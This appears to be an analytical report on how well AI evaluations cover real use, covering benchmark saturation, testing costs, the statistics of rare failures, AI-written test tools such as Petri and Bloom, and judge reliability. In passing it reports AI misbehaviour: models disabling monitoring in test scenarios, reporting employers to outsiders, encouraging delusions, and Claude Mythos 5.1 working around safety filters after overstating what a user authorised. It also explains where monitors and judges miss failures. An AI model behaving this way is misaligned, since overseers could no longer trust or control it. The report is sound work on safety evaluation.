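*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a test that is much harder than its predecessor but also narrower. It consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved as of August 2026, which Bloom selected from 652 for their interest and difficulty. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The test restores much room for improvement but adds no area of work outside mathematics.

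SWE-bench Pro is broader than SWE-bench Verified, at least within programming. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python, while Pro has 731 in four programming languages. All of these tasks still involve changing existing software, so measuring coverage by occupation would show little difference between the two benchmarks.

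GDPx, a November benchmark of professional work from the research firm SemiAnalysis, spans eleven fields and allows eight hours per task, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one task, a model has to find the relevant facts for a company takeover among about 2,000 files, whereas the older GDPval supplies everything a model needs in the instructions. GDPx therefore covers more of a professional's job. But its designers left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect early AI revenue to come from elsewhere.

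Some new tests do measure different abilities. Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses a complex board game to test whether a system learns from experience. Axios describes a June cybersecurity benchmark from the testing firm Irregular that includes running code on a remote machine, gaining extra permissions and reaching a restricted network. Isolated puzzles may leave out these parts of a real attack.

A set of benchmarks can also lose kinds of task when its tests are replaced. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the firm's current index of model ability and 14 "legacy" tests. At least four of the nine, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, are new versions or harder selections of legacy tests. Three others test knowledge work, which suggests a move towards ordinary jobs. But the legacy list includes two tests set in banking and telecoms, and no test in the current index is named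 for either industry. The firm may have retired tests for reasons other than saturation.

There is reason to expect replacements for saturated benchmarks to become harder faster than they become broader, because a test separates the best models only if its tasks are near the limit of what those models can do. A designer who wants a useful ranking therefore leaves out easy work, as Liu and colleagues did when they built OmniStepBench.

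### When saturation widens the gap

Saturation can widen the coverage gap if evaluators retire a saturated benchmark and its replacement covers fewer kinds of task. Saturation alone does not change how many kinds of task people give AI or how many a benchmark contains. Suppose evaluators test 400 of the 1,000 kinds of task in use, and 50 of the 400 appear only in a saturated benchmark. If they replace it with a harder one that contains 20 of those 50 and adds no new kinds, they will test 370. Keeping the old benchmark would avoid this loss. This is often worth doing for alignment, because a new model may fail scenarios that its predecessors passed.

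A saturated capability benchmark still covers the same kinds of task but can no longer detect improvement, so evaluators who want informative tests of many kinds of task have to keep replacing their benchmarks. In a steady state, the number of kinds with an informative test is the number evaluators write tests for each year multiplied by the number of years a test stays informative. If they write tests for 100 kinds a year and each test stays informative for four years, they have informative tests for 400 kinds. If each test stays informative for only one year, they have 100, and they would have to write tests four times as fast to get back to 400.

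Alignment tests do not have to follow this pattern. A test that every model passes remains useful as long as its scenarios stay realistic and out of the training data, so evaluators can keep using old tests as they add new ones.

Rapid saturation therefore supports the claim that the gap widens mainly for tests of what systems can do, and only if evaluators write broad replacements too slowly. The evidence on both saturation and replacement is incomplete. The short lifetimes come from a few prominent benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks of different ages at one time instead of following them until they saturated. Nobody has used a single classification to count the kinds of task in retired benchmarks and their successors. How fast evaluators can write replacements depends on what a good test costs and whether AI can write one.

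## What evaluations cost and what more money buys

An evaluator pays for use of the model, the environments agents work in, experts who write and check tasks, and often people who attempt the same tasks for comparison. Testing also takes calendar time before a release. Cheaper AI reduces only some of these costs, and an evaluator with more money can add runs much more easily than good new tasks.

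### Where the money goes

| Cost | When evaluators pay it | Effect of cheaper AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | Every run | Large, unless the new model uses more tokens or costs more per token |
| Environments | Once per benchmark, plus repairs | Partial, because agents can write some of the test software |
| Writing and checking tasks | Once per task, plus corrections | Partial, because AI can draft tasks but experts still check them |
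| Human baselines | Once per task | None while people must do the task themselves |
| Calendar time | Every new model | Small |

Setting up test environments can cost about as much as running the tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person a week. If an engineer's week costs $4,000, setting up nine benchmarks would cost $36,000, while the team spent about $40,000 on computing for all its runs. The researchers built shared test software that cut set-up to hours, but they still had to make repairs, for instance when a change to OpenAI's interface broke several agents. They also paid for one agent's runs on a customer-service benchmark, then had to discard the results because of a data leak.

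Expert time is harder to reduce. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Checking an answer independently takes much of the same work. At four hours per problem and $100 an hour, one independent check of 350 problems would cost $140,000. Too little checking leaves errors in the benchmark, and Epoch AI later had to correct or remove 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems.

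AI can do some of the writing. For the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 formal statements from an existing library and had AI write the other 18. Bloom, a mathematician, then checked that each of the 18 matched the original problem. A program checks the proofs, so scoring needs almost no expert time, but few kinds of work can be scored this way.

A human baseline records how well people do on the tasks used to test a model. Epoch AI offered participants in its *FrontierMath competition* $150 for four and a half hours, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool for the top performers. Baselines for long tasks cost much more. Three attempts at each of METR's 31 longest tasks would take 744 expert hours, which would cost $74,400 at $100 an hour. Evaluators can reuse a baseline for every later model, so its cost per model depends on how long the benchmark lasts. That $74,400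 comes to $3,720 per model if the benchmark is used for 20 models, but $14,880 if it saturates after five.

Money can shorten testing only up to a point. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. But a developer that allows two weeks between finishing a model and releasing it can't complete a 19-day run like the longest one on MirrorCode, whatever it pays.

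### What a run costs

Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at an average of about $1.84 per run, but costs differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Higher reasoning effort, which costs more, lowered accuracy in the majority of runs.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses later data from the same leaderboard and puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. However, its price table lists only seven benchmarks, whose medians add up to $790. The most expensive single pass, on the general-assistance benchmark GAIA, cost $2,829 before discounts for repeated input.

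*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices in June 2026 for three newer models on programming and assistance benchmarks. The table lists some of these with the other measured prices.

| Test | Tasks | One pass | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven leaderboard benchmarks, median agent | 982 | $790 | $0.80 |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | 500 | $715 to $935 | $1.43 to $1.87 |
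| SWE-bench Multimodal, three models | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | $1.24 to $4.39 |
| Commit0, three models | 54 | $64 to $674 | $1.19 to $12.48 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | about $20,000 | about $290 |

The last row is so much higher because each attempt can use up to $300 and 72 hours, and nearly all ran out of budget. These prices are for one attempt per task, and a single attempt can be a misleading measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further attempts by GPT-6 Astra with larger budgets and different agent software. These attempts raised the number of problems solved from two to five, and total spending to over $220,000. Two of the five were each solved in only one of three attempts, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems solved none.

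By 29 October, people and AI systems using any method had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The official score of 3% therefore measures only what this model can do for $300 a problem. A test meant to rule out a dangerous ability would need a much larger budget.

### The price of ruling out rare failures

Showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, by the rule of three. Those runs would cost about $550,000 at $1.84 each, or $30 million at $100 each, a plausible price for a job that takes an agent many hours.

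These are small sums for a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic spends $550,000 in about seven minutes and $30 million in less than seven hours.

Getting the same assurance for each kind of task separately would cost much more. For 1,000 kinds, the runs would cost about $550 million at the lower price and $30 billion at the higher one, which is three-quarters of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute. Thirty runs of each kind would cost only $55,000 or $3 million in total, but could not rule out failure rates of up to about 10%. A rich developer can therefore afford to run a few tests on almost every kind of task, but not to rule out rare failures in every kind of long task.

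These sums also exclude the cost of writing the scenarios. Running the same few scenarios thousands of times reveals little about the rest of real use, so the 300,000 runs need a large and varied supply. If each run had its own scenario and an expert spent an hour writing each one, the work would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years. At $100 an hour, it would cost $30 million, more than 50 times as much as the cheaper runs. Using AI to write the tests might save labour on this scale.

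Reviewing results is more manageable. If software flagged 1% of the runs and an expert spent ten minutes on each flagged run, the review would take 500 hours, but it would miss any problems in the runs the software didn't flag.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens used by the lowest market prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. The estimated factors were 5.3 for science questions, 11.7 for competition mathematics and 4.7 for software repair. The software estimate is very uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost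 may not have fallen at all.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a better score takes 100 times as much computation, the better score costs ten times as much. Newer models are often larger, and they write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. Across all the models in the data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose.

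Which trend matters depends on what the evaluator is testing. The falling price helps a business that wants last year's level of ability from a cheaper model, and an evaluator whose judge model does routine scoring that an older model could do. But a developer about to release its most capable model has to test that model and pay its price. If the cost per run grew from $1.84 at the slowest rate for the best models, it would be $5.52 after one year and about $17 after two. At the fastest rate, it would be $33 after one year.

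Those growth rates are rough because they come from only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Testing budgets may also grow. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing about fourfold a year. A testing budget that grew at the same rate would buy more runs each year if the cost per run tripled annually, but far fewer if that cost rose 18-fold.

Researchers also disagree about how fast prices are falling. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were falling thirteenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline of about 40% a year in the price per token at constant quality, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, whereas Zhu estimates how list prices across the whole market relate to ability.

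The price per completed task is more useful to evaluators than the price per token, because a model with cheap tokens may use many of them. Zhu's data do not show whether the price per task is rising or falling. In the longest of three series, it rises by about 36% a year, but the interval runs from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. The main weakness is that the number of tokens each model needs per task comes from one measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. He has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version. His data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they do not contradict it.

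Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that high running costs may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. This is a good reason to expect today's expensive tests to become affordable, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model. A test that costs $30 million now may cost $3 million next year on an equally capable model, but by then people will have used the first model for a year.

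Rising evaluation costs affect outside testers most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that long agent benchmarks are becoming too expensive for academic groups, which leaves much of the work to private firms that publish only part of their data.

### Cheaper ways to rank systems

Evaluators can save money by choosing tasks that best separate one system from another. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed in 30% to 70% of attempts. The information a task gives about differences in ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that pass. A task that half of attempts pass is therefore about 25 times as informative as one that 99% pass (0.25 versus 0.01).

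The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, with average rank correlations above 0.9. It saved a median of about $447 per agent on the six benchmarks with price data. Evaluators must first run at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark to identify which tasks to keep. The method failed on one scientific programming benchmark, where only four of the 65 tasks were of medium difficulty.

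Stopping runs early also reduces cost. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on more than 21,000 records of earlier runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The software runs both after each step and stops the run once either prediction passes a confidence threshold. On three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were right. Agents' scores changed by one or two percentage points on average, and the rank correlation with full runs was at least 0.959.

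Both methods work for rankings because the order stays the same when errors affect all systems similarly or when tasks that every system passes are removed. Safety tests often depend on those tasks. A scenario in which models misbehave in 1% of runs has a 99% pass rate, so Ndzomga's filter would discard it. The filter would also discard a hacking task that no model can yet do, though the first success would be an important warning. Ndzomga advises against using the reduced tests to make claims about absolute ability.

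Early stopping has a similar weakness. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent made the correct repair at step 23 of 45, so stopping there would have given the right score at about half the cost. But the evaluation would have missed anything harmful the agent did in the last 22 steps, and many of the unsafe acts that Rahman and colleagues found came late in long runs. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time is also no use for detecting a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

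Stopping a run at the first harmful act saves little when such acts are rare. The evaluator can stop there because the run has already failed, but if 1% of runs contain a harmful act, the other 99% still have to continue to the end.

### When more tasks stop helping

Even for rankings, a larger benchmark is not always a more reliable one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how far a ranking of models would survive a change of tasks or of agent software. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Leaving out a random term that shrinks as either tasks or software are added, it is

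reliability = M / (M + S/s + T/t)

M is the variation from lasting differences between models. S is the variation that arises because different models work better with different agent software, and s is the number of software packages in the test. T is the variation that arises because different models do better on different tasks, and t is the number of tasks.

Suppose M and S are both 1 and T is 10. With two packages and 50 tasks, the reliability is 0.59. Infinitely many tasks would eliminate T/t but not S/s, so reliability would rise only to 0.67. Keeping the 50 tasks and adding two more packages would raise it to 0.69.

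In the data from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its own software, were already very reliable, at 0.935 or higher. A buyer choosing between finished products can therefore trust these rankings more than a researcher comparing the underlying models can. The numerical scores were less reliable than the rankings, which matters for safety rules that apply once a score crosses a threshold.

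Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helped much more. Using a statistical model, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. With about 14 tasks from each of the nine, they project about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set. Some of the estimates behind these projections are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three software packages. The calculation also assumes that setting up another benchmark costs nothing.

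The result favours breadth, since the cheapest way to get a stable ranking also covers more kinds of work. It does not reduce the number of runs needed to rule out failures within each kind. Fourteen runs without a failure still leave failure rates of up to about 19% possible. To rule out a 1% failure rate in each of the nine areas, an evaluator would need about 300 runs per area. At $1.84 per run, that would cost only about $5,000. But just two of the nine benchmarks have 300 tasks, so evaluators would have to write about 1,590 new ones to avoid repeating tasks.

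## Whether AI-generated evaluations extend coverage

An evaluator who can afford hundreds of thousands of runs still needs varied scenarios, and AI models can now write them. The case for automation is that a model able to do a new kind of work usually also knows enough about it to describe a realistic case, play the user and recognise a bad result. Each advance that leads people to use AI more widely would then also improve the tool that writes the tests, while the price of a given level of ability falls. Saturation would matter less, because evaluators could replace a saturated test in days. If all this holds, coverage could keep up with use however fast use grows.

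There is good evidence that AI speeds up writing evaluations, but much weaker evidence that the extra tests cover previously untested parts of real use.

### From short questions to simulated jobs

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write large sets of short questions about how a model would behave, such as whether it would try to avoid being shut down. These tests took little work to produce, but the tested model mostly picked an answer, so they measured its descriptions of itself more than its behavior.

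Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool that tests models in whole conversations and simulated jobs. A researcher describes a scenario in a "seed instruction", typically a paragraph long, and an auditor model acts it out. In one scenario, the auditor plays a hospital administrator who asks the tested model to review a patient's case. The files show that administrators shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments, and that the tested model could switch off the monitoring. The auditor makes up the files and tool results as it goes, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

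Anthropic used Petri to run 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In the transcripts, researchers noticed models reporting their employers to outsiders for supposed wrongdoing. In follow-up tests, some models did this even when the company was only dumping clean water into the ocean. Petri can therefore help researchers identify additional behaviours worth testing.

Petri is also fast. The researchers had spent more than an afternoon building an evaluation of how much models rely on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. The second attempt was bound to be easier, since they already knew what they wanted to test.

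### How Bloom measures one behaviour

Petri explores many behaviours, whereas Bloom uses four stages to measure how often one named behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of several behaviours, including delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's delusions instead of grounding the conversation in reality.

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts (two in this case). It then writes an account of how the behaviour works and why it matters.
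2. In the ideation stage, a model writes scenarios. One might involve a user who believes she can talk to her dog by telepathy. The scenario describes the user, the tested model's instructions and how the behaviour might appear.
3. In the rollout stage, a model plays the user for five turns and adapts to the tested model's replies. In scenarios with tools, it also makes up what the tools return.
4. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a "meta-judge" reports on the whole set.

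Gupta and colleagues took a few days to prepare tests of four behaviours in 16 models. The tests used three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in total. A score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence of the behaviour. The results differed widely between models. On delusional sycophancy, Anthropic reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% for its own Claude Opus 4.5.

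To check whether Bloom's rates reflect how models actually behave, the researchers made ten altered versions of Claude models, each instructed to show one odd trait, such as flattery. For nine of the ten traits, Bloom measured clearly higher rates in the altered model than in the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading those transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

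This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour that somebody has described. But the researchers gave the altered models and Bloom the same descriptions, so the experiment does not show how well Bloom would detect a trait that nobody had thought to describe.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, while GPT-OSS-120B had 0.23. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The true value is probably a little below 0.86, because Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 judges on these transcripts and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes they had seen it make.

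### What the extra tests add

If coverage is the number of pairs of task type and behaviour tested, 100 Bloom scenarios for one behaviour add at most 100 pairs, all involving that behaviour, which somebody must first choose. When Anthropic released Petri, it wrote that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and were most useful for refining people's ideas and producing variations.

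Models have improved much since that assessment in October 2025, but people still supply the ideas for tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. The developers spent most of their time on this work listing possible behaviours and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's larger internal test, describes 2,300 sessions per model based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

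An AI model could draw up the list of behaviours to test instead, for example by turning each rule in a developer's published code of conduct into a test case. That would probably add many behaviours quickly, but only ones the rules cover.

The mix of scenarios also depends on which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues compared models that wrote questions to test for political bias. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The model that plays the user can also affect scores. One altered Claude model became more and more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was only about 1 point above the ordinary model's when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points when the other models did.

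None of these mixes is based on the deployment distribution. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could elicit a behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". A model that misbehaves in 10% of generated scenarios could misbehave far more or less often in real use. Replaying real conversations avoids this problem, because users determine the mix.

Simulated tools limit coverage in another way. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom cannot capture behaviour that depends on real consequences, such as changes to actual files. In a simulated job, the disk fills up only if the model simulating the computer writes that it has. Anthropic adds that an auditor model may be unable to imitate complex software or specialised work. Simulation is therefore likely to be weakest for the difficult technical jobs that people have only recently begun to give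 agents.

Evaluators can partly solve this by testing models inside real software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an addition to Petri that runs a model in a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the agent's own instructions and tools. The agent works in an isolated environment, so it can change real files without harming anyone. This extends coverage to real coding agents, which the original Petri could only imitate, but not yet to other kinds of agents.

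Making a scenario more realistic can make it less informative. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic moved opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material. Some models then missed the opportunities. If a model never notices that it could read private files, the run still counts as a test of whether it would, but provides almost no evidence either way.

### Why 50 tests can count as 17

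Anthropic found that models were good at turning one seed instruction into a set of similar ones. This multiplies tests quickly, but a model that behaves well in one version will probably behave well in the next. Statisticians have the same problem when they survey people in groups, such as pupils from the same school, and they correct for it with a formula:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

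Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, every version counts as a separate test. If ρ is 1, all versions of a scenario give the same result and count as one test.

Bloom's diversity setting controls how many versions of each scenario it generates. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of 10 scenarios in five versions each. If the correlation between results on versions of the same scenario (ρ) is 0.5, the 50 tests estimate the failure rate only as precisely as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent tests would. If the model passed all 50, an evaluator who treated them as independent would rule out failure rates above about 6%, when the results only rule out rates above about 16%.

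Adding more versions hardly helps. Expanding the original 50 tests to 1,000, with 100 versions of each of the 10 scenarios, raises the effective number only from about 17 to about 20. The effective number cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which is 20 here, however many versions there are. Adding 40 new, unrelated scenarios to the original 50 tests would instead raise the effective number to about 57.

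The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but results from Bloom suggest the real value is well above zero. When Gupta and colleagues varied 10 scenarios, some consistently elicited the behaviour, some consistently failed to, and the rest gave mixed results. Evaluators can calculate ρ from their own scores and report the effective number alongside the actual one.

### Blind spots in common

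Suppose a model lacks the information that a certain transfer of customer data is illegal. It makes the transfer when a user asks, leaves the case out when an evaluator asks it to write tests, and doesn't flag the transfer when it judges another model's transcript. If the test writer, the judge and the tested model all lack this information, the tests will miss the failure however many there are.

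If the same AI model writes both the tests and the training examples, both can miss the same kinds of task, and failures can concentrate there. Suppose the tests cover the kinds of task that make up 90% of requests. The tested model might then fail on 0.1% of those requests and 5% of the rest, in which case about 85% of all failures would come from the 10% of requests that the tests don't cover.

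Researchers have found little evidence of a related problem, AI judges favouring models from their own developer. Anthropic used five models as judges and found slight evidence of this bias. GPT-5, for example, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. A later benchmark paper, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), found negligible bias when a Claude model judged other Claude models. But a judge that favours no developer can still miss a kind of harm that every developer's models miss. Petrova and Burden accept that AI judges may share blind spots, particularly for subtle misbehaviour that leading models also fail to recognise.

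Models from different developers may make different mistakes. *Petri*, a summary of how Anthropic used the tool of that name on Claude Mythos Preview, lists auditors from two developers and judges from three. Three judges that each miss 20% of harmful transcripts would all miss the same transcript 0.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and 20% of the time if their mistakes were identical. The real figure is probably in between, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

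In the Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic averaged the judges' scores. If only one of three judges notices a harmful act, the average may look unremarkable, so evaluators should also read the transcripts on which judges disagree most.

### The limit set by human checking

People often check AI-written tests before using them, and the time this takes can limit how many tests they produce. Suppose checking takes 20% of the work of making a test and AI does the rest. A team that used to make 100 tests a month can now make at most 500, by spending all its time checking. In general, if checking takes a share c of the work, output can rise to at most 1/c times its previous level.

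That fivefold increase happens only once. If the breadth of use tripled every year, it would cancel out the gain in about a year and a half. After that, the number of tests could grow only as fast as the hours people spend checking them.

Petrova and Burden's benchmark shows how human review can become a bottleneck. They ran 904 scenarios, covering 37 behaviours, on 24 models. They used Bloom to write some scenarios and Petri to discover others, and wrote the rest by hand. People reviewed every machine-made scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behaviour. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing 904 scenarios would take 226 hours, which is manageable, but reviewing 100,000 would take 25,000 hours.

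Checking a random sample gets around this limit. Suppose an AI system writes 100,000 scenarios and experts find no faults in 300 of them chosen at random. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the scenarios are faulty, and the same 300 checks would be enough for a million. This works less well if the experts do find faults, because they might learn that about 30% of the scenarios are faulty without knowing which ones. Sampling also can't reveal the kinds of situations that the system never writes about.

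### How well AI checks evaluations

If AI could check tests as well as people do, human hours would no longer limit how many tests could be made. The most direct evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon's cloud division. They built EvalAgent, a tool that reads an agent's code and records of its runs, then writes an evaluation of it, including the scoring program. They compared EvalAgent with simpler methods on AgentEvalBench, a collection of 20 agents for work such as hotel search and medical document processing. Each method wrote two evaluations per agent, one from a general request and one from a specific one.

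The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of evaluations that run and produce meaningful results on the first attempt. An evaluation fails if, for example, it gives every run a score of zero or uses invented data. The table shows the results with two underlying models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the stronger of the two.

| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 15.0% | 17.5% |
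| Coding assistant, agent's code only | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Coding assistant, code and run records | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Coding assistant that plans first | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | 62.5% | 65.0% |

These results only modestly support the premise that better models write better tests. The stronger model did better with four of the five methods, but it raised EvalAgent's score by only 2.5 percentage points. The instructions, code templates and up-to-date software documentation that Zhou and colleagues built into EvalAgent made much more difference. With Sonnet, EvalAgent scored 35 points more than an assistant that also planned first but lacked these aids. This still supports the case for automation, because people can prepare such aids once and reuse them for many agents.

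The assistant that saw only the code did almost as well as EvalAgent, but some of its evaluations tested stand-in code instead of the agent's real behaviour. Other assistants wrote evaluations that scored by counting keywords. One evaluation of a travel-planning agent gave "the museum was closed" the same score as a detailed plan for a visit.

Many of the remaining failures look easy to fix. With Sonnet, 14 of EvalAgent's 40 evaluations failed, nine of them because of the same programming mistake. Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%.

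To test whether AI can check evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5 and three human experts each compared EvalAgent's evaluations with those of the assistant that planned first. Claude chose the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases. On individual aspects, such as the relevance of the measures or the quality of the plan, it agreed with them in 150 of 200 judgements (75%).

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because EvalAgent usually won. The experts preferred it in 79.5% of comparisons, with each aspect apparently counted as a separate comparison. A checker that always chose EvalAgent would have agreed with them on about 80% of the individual judgements, more than the AI checker did. Always choosing EvalAgent would probably have matched most of the overall verdicts too, since the AI checker chose it in about nine out of ten cases.

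More importantly for coverage, every method worked from the same records of runs, so the experiment tested how well AI decides what to measure and writes the scoring, but not whether it can find new situations to test.

Petrova and Burden's results point to another weakness in automated checking. On 50 transcripts, the AI judge's scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84), but the judge and the raters disagreed widely about which listed faults had occurred (agreement was 0.11, where 1 is perfect). Vague criteria may explain part of this disagreement. But a judge that reaches the right verdict for different reasons than people do may stop reaching it when the scenarios are unfamiliar, as they would be in tests that extended coverage.

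Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company was still advising developers in November 2026 to validate AI graders against human experts.

### Coverage gained in later use

Petrova and Burden tested many more behaviours than the four in Bloom's first release. They drew up the list themselves from recorded incidents, experience attacking models, and published research. Their 904 scenarios average about 24 per behaviour, so a model that passed them all could still fail up to about 12% of the time on any one behaviour. They acknowledge that their process may miss failures that appear only in deployment or that require expertise they lack.

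Developers now rely on automated tests for release decisions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since combined Petri with Bloom and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use an automated audit mainly to compare models. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on that audit, and later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall. These comparisons are useful, but they do not show how much of real use the audit samples. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission controls, sometimes after overstating what the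 user had authorised.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model handled multi-turn conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor did, but handled those about tracking and surveillance worse. An evaluation that covered only one of these subjects would have missed the change in the other.

New tests can also be very specific. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download code. AI can write many scenarios to test for a behaviour like that once somebody has identified it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misbehaviour may occur only in particular contexts and be harder to find, and more harmful,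 than the company expects.

Few researchers measure the coverage gained rather than the number of tests produced. *Litmus* (2026) does so for a tool that reads an AI system's code and writes measures for evaluating it. The tool produced more measures than a rival, which tends to raise coverage, so the researchers cut its output to eight, the same number as the rival's. It still had much higher coverage in one of three cases (0.70 compared with 0.30) and tied in the other two. An automatic filter then removed 11 of 77 draft measures in a separate test, which cut redundancy by about a third without changing coverage.

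Researchers who automate attacks on agents also measure coverage. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) plots the combinations of risk and strategy reached as tests accumulate. *AutoPI* (2026) cautions that coverage can look high when the same list is used both to generate and to score the tests. The same problem could affect Bloom or Petri. If an AI model writes both the list of task kinds and a scenario for each, measured coverage will be 100% even if people use the system being tested for many kinds of tasks that aren't on the list.

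Planting faults in models would give a more independent measure. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company, but that is probably one of the easier faults to find. Researchers could instead plant faults that each appear in only one kind of task, without telling the auditors what to look for, and count how many the auditors find with and without AI-written tests.

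Evaluators could also sort generated scenarios and a random sample of real requests into kinds by the same rule. The gain in use coverage would be the share of requests whose kinds appear in the generated scenarios but not in the older tests. Nobody appears to have published this figure for Petri or Bloom. A Good–Turing estimate from the generated scenarios alone can't replace it. If a model keeps writing about the same few situations, very few kinds appear only once, so the estimate of what is missing would be close to zero even if most real requests were of kinds the model never wrote about.

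## Testing a new model on records of real use

A developer with a popular model doesn't have to invent every test scenario, because users have already supplied millions. Their requests include kinds of tasks that no person or AI model would have come up with for a test. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers described deployment simulation, in which a new model is tested before release by having it respond to past users' conversations. The method's main weakness is that people may use a more capable model in ways that the records don't include.

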